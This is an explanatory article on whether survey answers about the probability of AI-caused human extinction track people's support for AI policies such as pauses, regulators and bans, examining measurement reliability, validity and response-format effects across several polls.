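# Do unreliable probability answers hide a link between AI extinction beliefs and policy views?

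## What do these surveys measure, and why would a weak link be puzzling?

Some prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe the technology could end human civilisation, while others think the idea is absurd. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, puts it at effectively zero (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Pollsters have also asked the general public about this risk, often in the same surveys that ask what governments or companies should do about AI.

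These surveys collect both extinction estimates and policy preferences. An *extinction estimate* is the probability a respondent gives that AI will cause human extinction. A *policy preference* is whether the respondent supports or opposes a measure such as a pause in AI development, a new regulator or a ban. News reports tend to print the two results together, and it's natural to read the first as the reason for the second. Whether it is depends on how closely the two answers correlate across respondents and how well each question measures what it is meant to.

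### The questions people answer

AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) answered with a percentage to a question that began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction". The question also covered an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, in which people might survive but would no longer run their own affairs. Some participants saw a version with a 100-year limit, and others saw one that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

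Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused the question for the audience of a talk at Harvard, with two changes. They told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and they replaced the typed number with seven ranges, each labeled with a phrase, such as "unlikely" for 5–20%, "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%, and "near certain" for anything above 95%.

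Other pollsters use words instead of numbers. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) had Americans choose among phrases such as "slightly likely" and "moderately likely", once for the next 10 years and once for the next 50. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm Public First described the size of the risk with words such as "significant" and "almost certain" in a September 2026 poll for *Politico*. The *response format* is the way people must answer, whether by typed percentage, range or phrase.

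The policy questions vary at least as much. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked some respondents whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Others first read about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause, and some of those also read what the letter's critics had said. Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned a possible drawback, asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

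A person can easily want an AI regulator and reject a pause. So the link between extinction estimates and policy preferences depends on which pair of questions is compared, and it can be strong for one measure and weak for another.

### Why the answers should move together

We would normally expect people to want more done about a danger the more likely they think it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* makes a similar argument, that doubt about climate science delayed climate policy and doubt about AI safety could be catastrophic in the same way.

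A little algebra makes the expectation precise. Suppose someone is deciding whether a pause is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes extinction if nobody pauses, *d* the share of that risk a pause would remove, *L* the badness of extinction, and *C* the cost of pausing (later medical advances, say, or slower growth) in the same units as *L*. The pause is worth having if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

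If *d*, *L* and *C* are fixed, a higher *p* can only strengthen the case for a pause. So among people who disagree only about the probability of extinction, those who support a pause should give higher estimates than those who don't.

Suppose one respondent, Ruth, writes 5% and strongly backs a pause, while another, Daniel, writes 50% and opposes it. Daniel's stated probability is ten times Ruth's, so if they agreed on *d*, *L* and *C*, any calculation that favoured a pause for Ruth would favour it ten times as strongly for Daniel.

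Neither Ruth nor Daniel is necessarily confused. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and Ruth may think that is enough to justify a pause. For someone who wouldn't tolerate even a 1% risk, the difference between 5% and 50% doesn't affect whether to pause. Daniel may believe that a pause would achieve nothing because rival countries would keep developing AI. That makes *d* close to zero, so no value of *p* would justify a pause.

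One such pair is only a little odd, but it would be puzzling if a survey of a thousand people showed hardly any tendency for higher estimates to go with more support. Disagreement about *d*, *L* and *C* would make the trend noisier, but that alone shouldn't erase it. The trend would disappear only if the other considerations far outweighed the probability or pushed support in the opposite direction. They would push the opposite way if, for example, the people most convinced that AI will cause extinction were also the most convinced that a pause wouldn't work.

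There are three ways to read Ruth and Daniel, and a survey full of people like them:

- The numbers are bad measurements. Daniel wrote 50% because he had no idea, Ruth wrote 5% to mean "it could happen", and next week either might write something else. Ruth may in fact be the more worried of the two, and a close connection between belief and policy preference could sit behind answers that barely correlate.
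- The beliefs do not drive the policy view. Both numbers are sincere and steady, but Ruth wants a pause because she distrusts technology companies, and Daniel opposes one because he dislikes government interference. Better measurement would find the same weak link.
- Both are true. The real connection is modest, and poor measurement makes it look smaller still.

If beliefs about extinction don't drive policy preferences, a campaign that convinces people the risk is higher may win little support for a pause. If the link is real but people's probability answers are unreliable, the same campaign might work well, and a pollster who relied on the raw correlation would wrongly advise against it.

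All of this assumes that the link is weak, which needs to be checked. Elsey and Moss found that people who thought extinction more likely were more inclined to support a pause, though the pattern was less certain for an FDA-style regulator. *Public opinion about existential risk* asked American online workers how likely human extinction was from any cause and how high a priority preventing it should be for government, to test whether the two answers correlated.

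### What a correlation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 looks like

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of answers follow a straight line. To compute it, we measure how far each person's extinction estimate lies above or below the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). We do the same for their support for a pause, multiply the two results, and average the products over everyone. People who are high on both answers, or low on both, raise the correlation. Ruth and Daniel lower it because each is high on one answer and low on the other. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that either answer predicts the other exactly.

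The middle of the range is harder to picture. Suppose both sets of answers follow a bell curve, and we pick two respondents at random. With no correlation, the one with the higher extinction estimate will also favor a pause more strongly 50 times in 100. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 53, 0.3 to about 60, and 0.6 to about 70. On a graph with one dot per person, a correlation of 0.1 shows no visible pattern. At 0.3 a careful reader can see a slight tilt, and at 0.6 the tilt is obvious, though there would still be many people like Ruth and Daniel.

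The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one answer that a straight line based on the other answer accounts for. That share is 1% for a correlation of 0.1, 9% for 0.3 and 36% for 0.6.

Real extinction estimates needn't follow a bell curve. If most people give small numbers and a few write 90% or more, those few can dominate the correlation. Researchers often avoid this by ranking the answers to each question from lowest to highest and correlating the ranks, which gives Spearman's rank correlation. Elsey and Moss used it for the pairwise links among their questions. Neither kind of correlation establishes a cause, since people might support a pause first and then give a higher estimate to justify it.

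### Two bad bathroom scales

If you step on a wobbly bathroom scale three times in a minute, it might read 68, 74 and 71 kilos, though your weight hasn't changed. The readings aren't consistently too high or too low, so the average of many would be about right. Scatter like this, unrelated to the thing being measured, is called *random error*. In a survey, it could come from a careless click, a passing mood, or indecision between 5% and 10%.

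Another scale always reads two kilos heavy. If you weigh 71 kilos, it shows 73, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the fault. This is *systematic error*, which pushes answers in a consistent direction.

Only the wobbly scale is sure to weaken a correlation. If we weigh a thousand people on the heavy scale and compare their weights with their heights, every reading is two kilos too high, so the correlation is the same as a perfect scale would give. On the wobbly scale, some light people come out heavy and some heavy people come out light, so the correlation with height shrinks by an amount that depends on the size of the wobble. This weakening is called *attenuation*, and there is a formula for it.

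Kestin and Soares acknowledge that telling their audience to assume unimpeded development may have raised the estimates. If it raised every estimate by the same amount, the average would be too high for the original question, but any correlation with policy preferences would be unchanged.

Systematic error is more troublesome when it affects only one group. Suppose that people who are uneasy with percentages write 50% whatever they believe, and that the same people are lukewarm about a pause. The survey then contains a group with high estimates and low support. This lowers the overall correlation and could even make it negative, even if higher estimates go with stronger support among everyone else. If the uneasy group were keen on a pause, the same habit would make the link look stronger than it is.

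*Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, from 0 to 1. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If people's true weights have a standard deviation of 15 kilos and the scale's wobble has one of 5, the variances are 225 and 25, and the reliability is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.9. If the wobble is as large as the real differences, reliability falls to 0.5. Reliability also depends on how much the people being weighed differ. Among jockeys whose true weights have a standard deviation of only 3 kilos, the same 5-kilo wobble leaves a reliability of about 0.26. A question that separates people quite well in a national sample can therefore do so poorly in a group that mostly agrees.

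One way to estimate reliability is to ask the same people the same question twice and correlate their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this for four of its AI questions, none of them about extinction, with panel members it interviewed in early 2026 and again about four months later. Some people will have changed their minds in between, which lowers the correlation just as random variation in their answers would.

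Researchers usually reduce random error by asking several questions and averaging the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents to rate their agreement with three statements about slowing AI down, on a scale from 1 to 7, and combined the ratings into one score. One statement opposed regulation that slows AI, so the researchers reversed its rating first. The reversal also guards against a systematic error, because a respondent who agrees with every statement doesn't get the highest score. Surveys often measure policy preferences with several questions in this way, but they usually measure extinction estimates with only one.

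*Validity* is the degree to which a question measures the belief it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale can be consistent and accurate but still be a poor guide to how fit you are, because it measures weight. YouGov asked people how *concerned* they were that AI might end the human race. Even if someone gave the same answer every week for a year, it wouldn't be a probability, because, as Elsey and Moss point out, a respondent could take the question to be about how probable the outcome is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they personally feel.

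An answer can also be an invalid measure of belief about extinction because the question is about a different event. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and members of the public gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. This event is clearer than those in most polls, but it isn't extinction, and someone can consistently think such a catastrophe fairly likely and extinction close to impossible. The researchers' question about extinction or severe disempowerment has a milder version of the same problem, since a respondent who answers 20% may assign almost all of that probability to disempowerment.

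Elsey and Moss raise a more basic worry, that questions about such an unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions". Someone who had never considered whether AI might end humanity before seeing the question may have had no probability in mind, in which case there would be no hidden belief for better measurement to recover.

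## How closely do extinction estimates track policy views?

Surveys that measure risk beliefs and policy views in the same people have found correlations from about 0.2 to above 0.6. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what the researchers correlated. The low correlations are between typed percentages for human extinction from any cause and ratings of how much the government should prioritise preventing it. The high ones are between agreement with a set of statements about AI's dangers and agreement with a set of statements about slowing or banning AI. None of the surveys provides a correlation between a percentage for AI-caused extinction and support for a particular AI policy, although that is the link people usually have in mind.

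### A pause and a regulator

Elsey and Moss came fairly close on 14 April 2023. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, kept the 2,444 who passed their attention checks, and adjusted the results to match the US adult population. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% would support the FDA-style regulator and 21% would oppose it. Far fewer, 22%, thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next 10 years.

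Most supporters of either policy, then, didn't think extinction was even moderately likely. Even if all of the 22% who did backed a pause, 29 of the 51 percentage points of support would have come from everyone else. For the regulator, it would be 48 of the 70.

The same totals limit how strong the link can look. Suppose we reduce the answers to whether people think extinction is at least moderately likely and whether they support the policy. For a pause, the highest possible correlation is 0.52, which occurs if everyone who thinks extinction is that likely supports it and 37% of the others do. For the regulator, the highest is 0.35, with support at 100% and 62%. The regulator was so popular overall that there was less room for a gap between the two groups. These aren't strict limits on the real data, because the full range of answers contains more information than a yes or no, but they make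 the regulator's weaker pattern less surprising.

Elsey and Moss tested both links with multiple regression, which estimates how support varies with one answer while holding other answers fixed. They controlled for how much people worried about AI in daily life, whether they expected it to do more good or more harm, and their age, sex, race, region, education, income and party. The link between expecting extinction within 50 years and supporting a pause remained after these controls. For the regulator, the link was in the same direction but wasn't robust. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both policies, especially the pause.

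This is a harder test than a plain correlation. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone will probably also worry about it and expect more harm than good. Holding those answers fixed throws away whatever part of the connection runs through them. Take some invented numbers: belief in extinction (*E*) correlates 0.3 with support for a regulator (*S*), expected harm (*H*) correlates 0.5 with support, and the two beliefs correlate 0.5 with each other. Once expected harm is in the regression, the coefficient on belief in extinction (in standard deviations of support per standard deviation of belief) is

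(*r*<sub>ES</sub> − *r*<sub>HS</sub> × *r*<sub>EH</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>EH</sub>²) = (0.3 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.07.

The link has fallen from a moderate 0.3 to 0.07, even with no random error and no confused respondents. Which number better describes the effect of extinction beliefs depends on what causes the answers. If believing in extinction makes people expect harm, and expecting harm makes them want a regulator, 0.3 is the better summary. If a general dislike of AI produces all three answers, the effect is closer to 0.07. We can't distinguish these cases with a poll taken on a single day, so "not robust" in this poll is weak evidence that extinction beliefs are irrelevant to regulation.

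Elsey and Moss give no coefficient for either policy in their written account. Respondents also chose phrases to describe the likelihood of extinction. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% might both have picked "slightly likely", so we can't tell from the poll whether the first is keener on a pause.

### Typed percentages and government priority

The latest coefficient we have that is based on typed numbers dates from July 2018, and the question wasn't about AI. It comes from *Public opinion about existential risk*, by a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. The intern surveyed 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each typed the percentage chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years, and moved a slider to show how much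 the government should prioritise preventing extinction, from 0 (devote no resources to it) to 10 (make it the number one priority).

The correlations with the slider were 0.19 for the 50-year estimate and 0.18 for each of the other two. With 395 people, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.28, so the link was very probably real but weak, at least for these questions and this group. The 50-year estimates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in priority. The three correlations aren't independent confirmations, because they come from the same people and use the same slider answer from each person.

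A small number of respondents had a lot of influence on the result. The median 50-year estimate was 1%, and 34% of people typed 0, but 6% typed 50 or more. The mean was 8 and the standard deviation was 16, so the variance was 256. Each person who typed 50 or more was at least 42 points from the mean, a squared distance of at least 1,764. Six percent of 1,764 is about 106, so these people, about 24 in all, account for at least roughly two-fifths of the variance. If the correlations are ordinary ones, as the symbol *r* in the write-up suggests, and not rank correlations, they depend heavily on whether those 24 people meant what they typed.

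The priority rating also has problems. As the intern pointed out, one end of the slider mentioned resources and the other mentioned priority, and a person could think that preventing extinction should be a strategic priority without wanting to spend much on it. A reader commented under the study that people would probably ask the government to prioritise almost any issue they were asked about. If so, some of the variation in the ratings reflects how readily people call an issue a priority, which we wouldn't expect their extinction estimates to predict.

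The 0.19 figure also may not apply to AI. When Elsey and Moss asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Most people who typed a high number in 2018 were probably thinking of something other than AI, and any government action they had in mind may have been arms control. Still, the 2018 responses show that typed extinction percentages can be only weakly related to a policy rating, even when the policy is about extinction itself.

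### Much higher correlations from general risk

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports the strongest associations. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 US adults rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations. The average of the four ratings correlated 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and 0.64 with support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI.

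Both associations held up well when the researchers controlled for demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. With these controls, people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Adding perceived risk to the models raised the share of variation they accounted for from 28% to 46% for slowdown support and from 20% to 46% for ban support.

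How much of this belongs to extinction? The researchers published no separate correlation for that statement, but we can get a rough idea from how closely the four statements moved together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.88. For four statements with similar spreads, that implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two of them. A typical single statement would then correlate with slowdown support at about

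0.60 × √((1 + 3 × 0.65) / 4) ≈ 0.51,

and with ban support at about 0.55. The extinction statement may not have been typical. But for its correlation with slowdown support to be as low as 0.2, the other three would have had to average about 0.62. That could happen, though it would mean that extinction worked very differently from every other kind of harm.

There is some sign that respondents distinguished extinction from harm to future generations. Average agreement was 3.86 for extinction, just below the midpoint of the scale, and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Many respondents must have agreed that AI may harm their descendants but not that it will probably kill everyone. Their concern raises the risk score and may well lead them to support a slowdown, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

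Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychology studies online, found a similar overlap between different worries about AI. The average correlation across 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. So an answer about any one danger partly reflects how uneasy someone is about AI in general. The 0.60 may mostly reflect uneasy people wanting AI slowed down, which is worth knowing but isn't very surprising.

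The wording of the questions may also have inflated the correlation. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements raises the risk score, and agreeing with any of the three ban statements raises the ban score. People who tend to agree with every statement will therefore score high on both, and that habit alone can create a correlation. The slowdown score, which includes one reversed statement, correlated slightly less with risk, as we would expect if this habit mattered, but the gap was only 0.04 and could easily have other causes. The researchers checked for this kind of problem by testing whether a single factor dominated all the answers. It accounted for 37% of the variance, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they didn't regard the check as conclusive.

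Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and had to choose one from each pair, a method less easily distorted by people who tend to agree with survey statements. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose safety-focused proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-focused ones, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as riskier. After controlling for ideology, trust in government and several other characteristics, seeing high risk was also associated with stronger agreement that AI requires regulation.

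So the link between seeing AI as risky and wanting it controlled isn't limited to agree–disagree questions or to Americans in 2023. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI risk in general, though, which someone can rate as high because of job losses or surveillance. They also randomised the proposals but not perceptions of risk, so their experiment can show that a safety focus makes a proposal more attractive, but not that fear of AI causes that preference.

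A study of religious and secular beliefs about the end of the world suggests one way a pooled correlation could hide a real link between belief and policy views. According to PsyPost, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five categories of global risk, including a technological category that covered unregulated AI. They then asked whether participants would support extreme measures against that risk, such as spending a massive part of the national budget. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology's summary, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action, while people who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Two people who were equally sure that the end is coming could therefore give opposite answers about policy, and averaging their answers would make the belief look irrelevant.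 The summary covers all five kinds of risk, so the pattern may differ for AI.

### What AI researchers expect and what they want

AI researchers seem like the ideal people to ask, since most are used to numbers and have at least thought about the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question asked participants to suppose that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and the mean was 9%. Thirty-eight percent of researchers gave that category at least 10%.

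Respondents also chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. About 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". They were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes one of Daniel's possible reasons for opposing a pause, that rivals would carry on regardless.

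The paper reports the answers about extinction risk and the pace of AI progress separately, so we can learn almost nothing from the totals about whether the researchers who feared extinction also wanted slower progress. About 35% wanted slower progress, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. These could be nearly the same people or two groups with no members in common, and the similar percentages are not evidence that the groups overlap. If we treat each answer as a yes or no, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.94.

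We also can't safely assume that optimists want faster progress and pessimists want slower progress. Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. One of them might want faster progress because of the likely benefits, while another might want slower progress because they think a 5% chance of extinction is far too high. The team asked every participant the outcomes question, so the individual answers needed to calculate the correlation exist. The correlation would be one of the more informative numbers to publish on this subject, because it would measure how closely probability estimates track preferences about pace in a large sample.

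Severin Field compared experts' beliefs with their preferences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Respondents chose when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

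Field describes the link between preferred timing for AGI and views about the seriousness of AI risk as one of the strongest in the data. The text gives no coefficient, but Field's diagram connects two beliefs only if they correlate at 0.25 or more, so the correlation was presumably above 0.25. The beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown, and they preferred to build AGI sooner. Experts in the second saw AI as an agent that may escape control, expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation, and put more weight on precaution.

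Experts with different views on building AGI disagreed particularly sharply about whether we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon rated this claim 3.4 on average, while those who wanted never to build it rated it 1.8. The 1.6-point gap is larger than the whole sample's standard deviation of 1.3. This suggests that preferences about AGI depend on fairly specific beliefs about how a catastrophe would or wouldn't happen, and a single probability of extinction reflects only the end result of those beliefs.

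Field's survey has its own validity problem as evidence about extinction estimates. Someone who calls catastrophic risks "overstated" is comparing them with what other people claim. An expert who puts extinction at 5% could agree that the risks are overstated after hearing colleagues say 50%, while an expert who puts it at 1% could disagree after hearing colleagues call the idea absurd.

The sample's mix of professions could also explain a noticeable part of the correlation between views on risk and timing. Ten respondents, about 9% of the sample, were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Their average rating of the "overstated" item was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". If they differed from everyone else as much on timing as on risk, those ten people would produce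 a correlation of about 0.18 across the sample, even if risk and timing were unrelated within every profession. A strong correlation has to be well above 0.18, so the mix of professions is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Groups can differ without individuals correlating

Commentators often infer the link between extinction beliefs and policy views from group averages, which can mislead. In Elsey and Moss's poll, older Americans were less likely to think that AI could cause extinction, yet the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. If we compared only the age groups, we would conclude that fear of extinction makes people less keen on a pause. But among individuals, with age held fixed, people who thought AI could cause extinction were more likely to support one.

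Both patterns can be true at once. Older people may support a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as general caution about new technology, even if the people in each age group who most fear extinction support it most. Similarly, women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, but they supported a pause more.

Changes over time can be misread in the same way. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience before and after the talk at Harvard in March 2026, and 89 people completed both surveys. The average estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Even if the talk raised people's estimates, these figures don't show that the higher estimates strengthened their support. Of the 89 people, 29 raised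 their estimate, and the number who strongly agreed rose by about 11. Those 11 might all be among the 29, or none of them might be.

Kestin and Soares report several correlations between individuals' answers. People who were less familiar with the subject beforehand tended to raise their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change), and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (0.29). They don't report a correlation between the estimates and the priority question. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because by the end 85% of the audience had chosen the strongest possible agreement on priority. After the talk, 35% of the audience put the risk below 40%, so at least a fifth combined an estimate that low with the strongest agreement. Nearly everyone at a public event about extinction may already put the risk above the level at which they would call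 it a priority.

### The published associations

The gap between 0.19 and 0.60 is roughly what we would expect if a single typed percentage measures belief about extinction poorly and an average of four ratings measures it well. It's also what we would expect if the four ratings measure a broader attitude that is more closely tied to policy views than any belief about extinction is. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the two studies, because they differ in the cause of extinction, the response format, the number of questions, the policy, the sample and the year.

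| Survey | People | Belief | Policy preference | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public opinion about existential risk* | 395 US online workers, July 2018 | Typed percentage, extinction from any cause | Priority for government, 0–10 slider | 0.19 (50 years), 0.18 (100 and 500 years) |
| Elsey and Moss | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Phrases, AI extinction within 50 years | Pause on some AI research | Positive with other answers held fixed; no coefficient in the text |
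| Elsey and Moss | Same people | Same question | FDA-style regulator | Leaned positive, not robust |
| *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* | 1,099 US adults, May–July 2023 | Average of four risk ratings, one about extinction | Slowing AI down; banning advanced AI | 0.60; 0.64; none published for extinction alone |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Percentage, outcomes as bad as extinction | Preferred pace of AI progress | Reported separately in the results |
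| Field | 111 AI experts, published 2025 | Agreement with statements about risk | When to build AGI | "Strongly" correlated; no coefficient in the text |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries, December 2025 | General AI risk | Regulation; safety over innovation | Positive for both; not about extinction |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk, March 2026 | Percentage ranges, extinction or severe disempowerment | AI extinction risk as a global priority | No correlation in the results |

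## How much does the answer change with the response format?

The lowest correlations between extinction beliefs and policy views came from people who typed a percentage. If the same people would give very different probabilities in another format, we should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from those percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of human extinction as a percentage, and later in the form "1 in X". The median estimate was more than half a million times lower in the second format.

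### The same people, asked twice

The survey was a side project to a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for experts on global risks and for superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The graduates, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, gave a median of 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates gave 2%, compared with 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters at the end of the tournament.

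The public's answers looked quite sensible. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled wondering whether the team could have "just asked random people on the internet". But Karger also suspected that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

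The researchers therefore went back to the graduates with a list of ten probabilities for comparison. For example, the chance of a coin landing tails was 1 in 2, of dying from lightning in one's lifetime 1 in 300,000, and of a random newborn becoming US president 1 in 10 million. The graduates then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times smaller |
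|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000 |

A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Under the earlier condition for a worthwhile pause, *p* × *d* × *L* > *C*, the highest justifiable cost is 600,000 times lower with the second estimate. Hardly any industry-wide policy would be worth adopting to prevent 270 expected deaths, so anyone who uses a survey median in a cost–benefit calculation needs to know which estimate to believe.

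The ratio between the two medians barely changed with the format. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI in percentages, and twice as high in the "1 in X" format. Although both medians were far lower in the "1 in X" format, the graduates as a group seem to have kept a fairly stable view of how AI compares with all the dangers together.

### Was it the format or the examples?

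The follow-up used a new response format, but the graduates had also just read a list that included some tiny probabilities. Those examples may have acted as *anchors*, numbers in a question that pull answers towards themselves.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change lowered the answers. One expected the format to matter even with very few examples. This reader argued that people usually see odds such as "one in a million" in discussions of lotteries, and percentages in discussions of elections and other events with chances between about 5% and 95%. On this view, someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will pick a number that sounds extremely unlikely in the format they are given. Another reader thought that a list with many tiny probabilities would lower answers more than a switch from percentages to odds would, and offered a small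 bet on it. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

The format could affect answers by itself. To give 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type 0.0000033, and few people would think of doing that. In the "1 in X" format, making the probability ten times smaller takes only one more keystroke, an extra zero. But if X must be a whole number, the format allows no answer between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (certainty), so a person who believes the chance is 80% can't say so.

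The reader who blamed the examples proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. One group would answer in percentages after reading the small probabilities, such as 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. The other would answer in the "1 in X" format after reading about more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person eventually dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

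| AI extinction by 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Median 2% (original survey) | Not in the proposal |
| Examples include tiny probabilities | Proposed | Median 1 in 30 million (follow-up) |
| Only commoner events as examples | Not in the proposal | Proposed |

If the examples caused the drop, the percentage group would give tiny answers and the "1 in X" group would stay near 2%. If the format caused it, we'd see the reverse. But a list that stops at 1 in 100 is also an anchor, and it may keep answers high just as the original list pushed them down. A third new group that answers "1 in X" with no examples would show the effect of the format alone.

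The graduates had already answered the question once. Someone who had just said 2% and was then asked again, this time with a list of rare events, could reasonably infer that the researchers thought 2% was too high. Random assignment would also remove this problem, which neither reader mentioned.

In one variation the institute tried later, Karger explained, the researchers cut the smallest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. This is good evidence that the examples affected at least those people's answers to some extent, but it doesn't show that their beliefs changed. Karger pointed out that they may be badly miscalibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Someone who thinks the risk is lower than anything on the list will give a different number when the lowest option changes, even though their belief is the same.

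In the original follow-up, the median answer was 1 in 30 million, a third of the 1 in 10 million given in the example of a newborn becoming president. At least half of the graduates therefore gave a probability lower than that example, so copying the lowest example can't fully explain the answers unless the list included examples well below it.

### Experiments with known probabilities

Psychologists have checked people's estimates against the true probabilities for risks with known rates, which nobody can do for extinction. *Risk ladders* list familiar dangers in order of likelihood, so that people can place a new one among them. Three experiments in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) come close to the design the institute's readers wanted. Participants estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different numeric scales, such as "1 in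 x" and "x in 100,000", and some saw a ladder or a set of comparison risks.

The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparison risks reduced that effect. The comparison risks did curb gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less. This suggests that both readers were partly right: format matters even when everyone has the same examples, and examples can lower estimates for rare events. However, the experiments compared one way of writing frequencies with another, and people have at least some experience of everyday hazards. We therefore can't use these results to work out how much of a 600,000-fold drop in estimates of something that has never happened is due to the format and how much to the examples.

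Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002), in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, used a task that didn't involve beliefs about danger. They showed 80 psychology students screens of 50,000 black and white dots, with the white dots visible for two seconds, and asked what proportion was white. The true proportion was always between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Half of the students were meant to type a decimal, such as 0.005, and the rest filled in "1 in X".

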